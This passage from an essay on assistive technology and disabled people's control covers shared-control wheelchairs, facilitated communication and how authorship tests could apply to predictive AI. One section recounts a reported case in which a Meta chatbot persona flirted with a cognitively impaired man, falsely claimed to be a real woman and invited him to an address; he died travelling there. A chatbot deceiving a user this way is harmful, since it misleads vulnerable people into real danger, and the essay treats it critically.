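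Newer trials often study different drivers. *SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021) compared driving with and without an anti-collision module on three circuits of increasing difficulty, among people with neurological disorders who already used powered wheelchairs. *A feasibility study of a shared control powered wheelchair training program* (Smith, Tregobov and Miller, 2026) was a randomised trial with new wheelchair users who had spinal injuries. Someone who has driven for years, or whose memory is intact, may need quite different help from a care-home resident who forgets where she is going.

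*CoNav Chair* (2025) compared manual, shared and autonomous control of a wheelchair and found that the number of collisions differed significantly between them. Shared control also needed far fewer joystick adjustments than manual control, which the study interprets as a sign of lower physical and mental effort. This is plausible for physical effort, but a driver who has to watch for the wheelchair's mistakes may still be making a lot of mental effort.

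### Who worries about safety

Relatives and professionals often decide which assistive devices a person gets, and their worries may differ from that person's. *Exploring Barriers and Enablers for the Intention to Use Assistive Robotics* (Frennert, Persson and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews and workshops in Sweden and Spain with 39 people who had spinal cord injuries, 12 relatives and 26 health professionals. The discussions covered assistive robots in general and wearable robotic arms and fingers, which none of the participants had used.

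Relatives and professionals raised most of the concerns about reliability and safety. One professional imagined a robotic arm switching off while feeding someone and leaving the fork in the person's mouth. A relative said a robot should do a few basic things safely before it did a thousand others.

People with spinal cord injuries mentioned such dangers less often. They were more likely to doubt that they could operate a robot, or that it would be worth the trouble. One had tried a hospital's robotic arm and found it too large and complicated for daily life. They also worried about cost and about looking strange in public. One said, "People already look at us with a strange face".

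Users may still care about safety. The study was qualitative, so it didn't measure how strongly each group felt, and people who doubt they will ever get a robot have little reason to worry about its faults. Relatives may also have noticed dangers that users missed. But relatives and professionals were describing somebody else's needs. They could easily imagine an accident, and they wouldn't be the ones to go without the robot.

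The difference matters because professionals can control patients' access to aids. Several people with injuries said they didn't know what aids existed or whom to ask. One professional said there were many, including devices for eating and drinking whose names she had forgotten because she had never recommended them. A cautious professional can therefore keep a device from a patient by not mentioning it, and the patient may never learn it was an option.

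### Facilitated communication

People can also take control away from a disabled person while believing they are giving it to her. This has happened in facilitated communication, where a facilitator steadies the person's hand at a keyboard or letter board. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen popularised it in the United States around 1990. Supporters believed that many autistic people understood language well but couldn't control their movements well enough to show it. Parents began to receive fluent messages from children who had never spoken.

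A test can show who is writing. Researchers show the disabled person and the facilitator a picture each, without letting either see the other's, and ask the disabled person to type what she saw. If both see a cup, the word "cup" could have come from either of them. If she sees a key and the facilitator sees a cup, the typed word shows which of them wrote it.

Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published a test of this kind in 1993, with 12 autistic people and nine facilitators. When the facilitator and the autistic person saw different pictures, the only correct answers named what the facilitator had seen. When the facilitator saw no picture, no answers were correct. Other controlled tests had similar results, and a systematic review by Ralf Schlosser and colleagues in 2014 concluded that facilitators had written the messages.

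Supporters objected that formal tests made people too anxious to type. Even if anxiety caused wrong answers, it can't explain why those answers matched the facilitator's picture. The facilitators were generally sincere. They guided the typing with small movements they didn't know they were making, much as people do with a Ouija board.

The false messages did serious harm. In Maine in the early 1990s, Janyce Boynton facilitated messages in which a teenage girl seemed to accuse members of her family of sexual abuse, and the authorities removed the girl from her home. During a test, the girl saw a key, Boynton saw a cup, and the typed answer was "cup". Boynton gave up the method and later campaigned against it. The accusation hurt the family, but the girl was also a victim, because other people's words had hidden whatever she wanted to say. A person in her position may also miss the chance to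 learn to use a picture board or switch on her own.

Some of this carries over to AI that predicts what a disabled person wants to say. A language model given the conversation can produce fluent, fitting sentences on its own, so such sentences are poor evidence that the user wrote them. Researchers could adapt the picture test by giving the software a context that suggests a cup while the user looks at a key. If a tool offers several replies, they could shuffle the order. A user who still always picks the top one probably isn't choosing the words.

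Much about facilitated communication doesn't carry over to assistive AI. A person who types with her eyes doesn't need a facilitator to hold her hand. Researchers can also switch the language model off, run the same signals through the decoder again and see what changes, which they can't do with a facilitator. Harrell has in effect passed a version of the test, because his decoder reproduced sentences he copied from a screen even though it received only his brain activity. That is strong evidence that he controls the output, although a copying task gives the language model less chance to supply the content than a long conversation does.

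Failing such a test would show only that the system didn't convey the person's message, not that she had nothing to say. Someone with a cognitive impairment might fail because she hadn't understood the task, so researchers should first check that she can do a simpler version without the software, such as pointing to the picture she has just seen.

### The man who set out to meet a chatbot

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey, died on his way to meet a chatbot, Reuters reported in August 2025. A stroke years earlier had left him cognitively impaired, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He began exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta had created. The chatbot flirted with him, assured him that it was a real woman, and invited him to an address in New York.

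In March 2025 he packed a suitcase. His family tried to talk him out of going, and the police said they couldn't make him stay. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

He wanted to know whether there was a woman to visit, and the chatbot miscommunicated by falsely claiming to be real and giving him an invitation and address that made the claim believable. It may also have misread his first message, a single letter "T" that looked like a typing slip, by treating it as the start of a conversation. The flirting was a different kind of problem, because Meta had designed a persona that could flirt. The fall was an accident, but he wouldn't have been hurrying to that train if the chatbot had told him the truth.

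He was vulnerable mainly because he had trouble noticing the error. He could type well enough to hold a conversation, and he had a family who wanted to help. The chat carried a notice that an AI had generated the messages, but he evidently gave more weight to the chatbot's assurances.

The principle of dignity of risk would support a man's right to take a train to see a woman his family distrusted. Locking the door would have overridden that right, and the police were in a difficult position because he was an adult who wanted to leave. A truthful answer from the chatbot about whether she was real would have protected him without restricting him. Meta could have required that answer for every user, without assessing anyone's cognitive ability.

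### Safeguards that users can adjust

A user may want strong assistance on one day and little on another. The two drivers who completed How and colleagues' trial each had one day without the system when they had far more collisions than on other days. The researchers therefore recommend several levels of assistance to suit different people and the same person's changing abilities. Many of the people Frennert and colleagues spoke to described pain and fatigue that varied from day to day, so a level chosen once at a clinic would often be wrong for them too.

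Wang and colleagues argue that users of software agents need levels of control between delegating a whole task and doing it all by hand. Ann could let her assistant add appointments freely but require it to ask before cancelling one. She could also let her daughter see the calendar but not the medical notes.

There is some evidence that adjustable help works. In two projects summarised by How and colleagues, children with disabilities learned to drive wheelchairs with adjustable assistance. In one, three of four children developed at least three independent driving skills, and in the other, all five needed less help after several sessions. But neither project had a comparison group, and in at least the first, adults chose the level of help. In the popcorn experiment, most wheelchair users called for help at some point, although most preferred the joystick.

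Other evidence is less favourable. In Yan's simulation, people who wrote their own rules for an agent blocked fewer unrequested actions than those who approved each action individually. Settings also have to be usable. If changing the level of assistance takes six menus, a person with poor memory cannot do it in practice, so her relatives will choose for her or the manufacturer's default will stay in place.

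A user could choose some of her future protections in advance. While her memory is still good, Ann might ask the assistant to phone her daughter if Ann misses two medical appointments. If she objects to the call two years later, her earlier request doesn't settle whether the assistant should make it. She understood the risk better when she made the request, but her privacy is at stake now.

Article 12's safeguards suggest how to limit the damage if someone else does have to restrict her. The restriction could cover a single function, expire after a few weeks unless somebody renews it, and be reviewed by someone independent of both her family and the manufacturer. For example, a wheelchair might stay below walking speed near a staircase for a month after a fall, and otherwise go where its driver steers. A trial could measure whether such limits prevent injuries without making people give up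 their wheelchairs, provided it counted the journeys people stopped making as well as the collisions.
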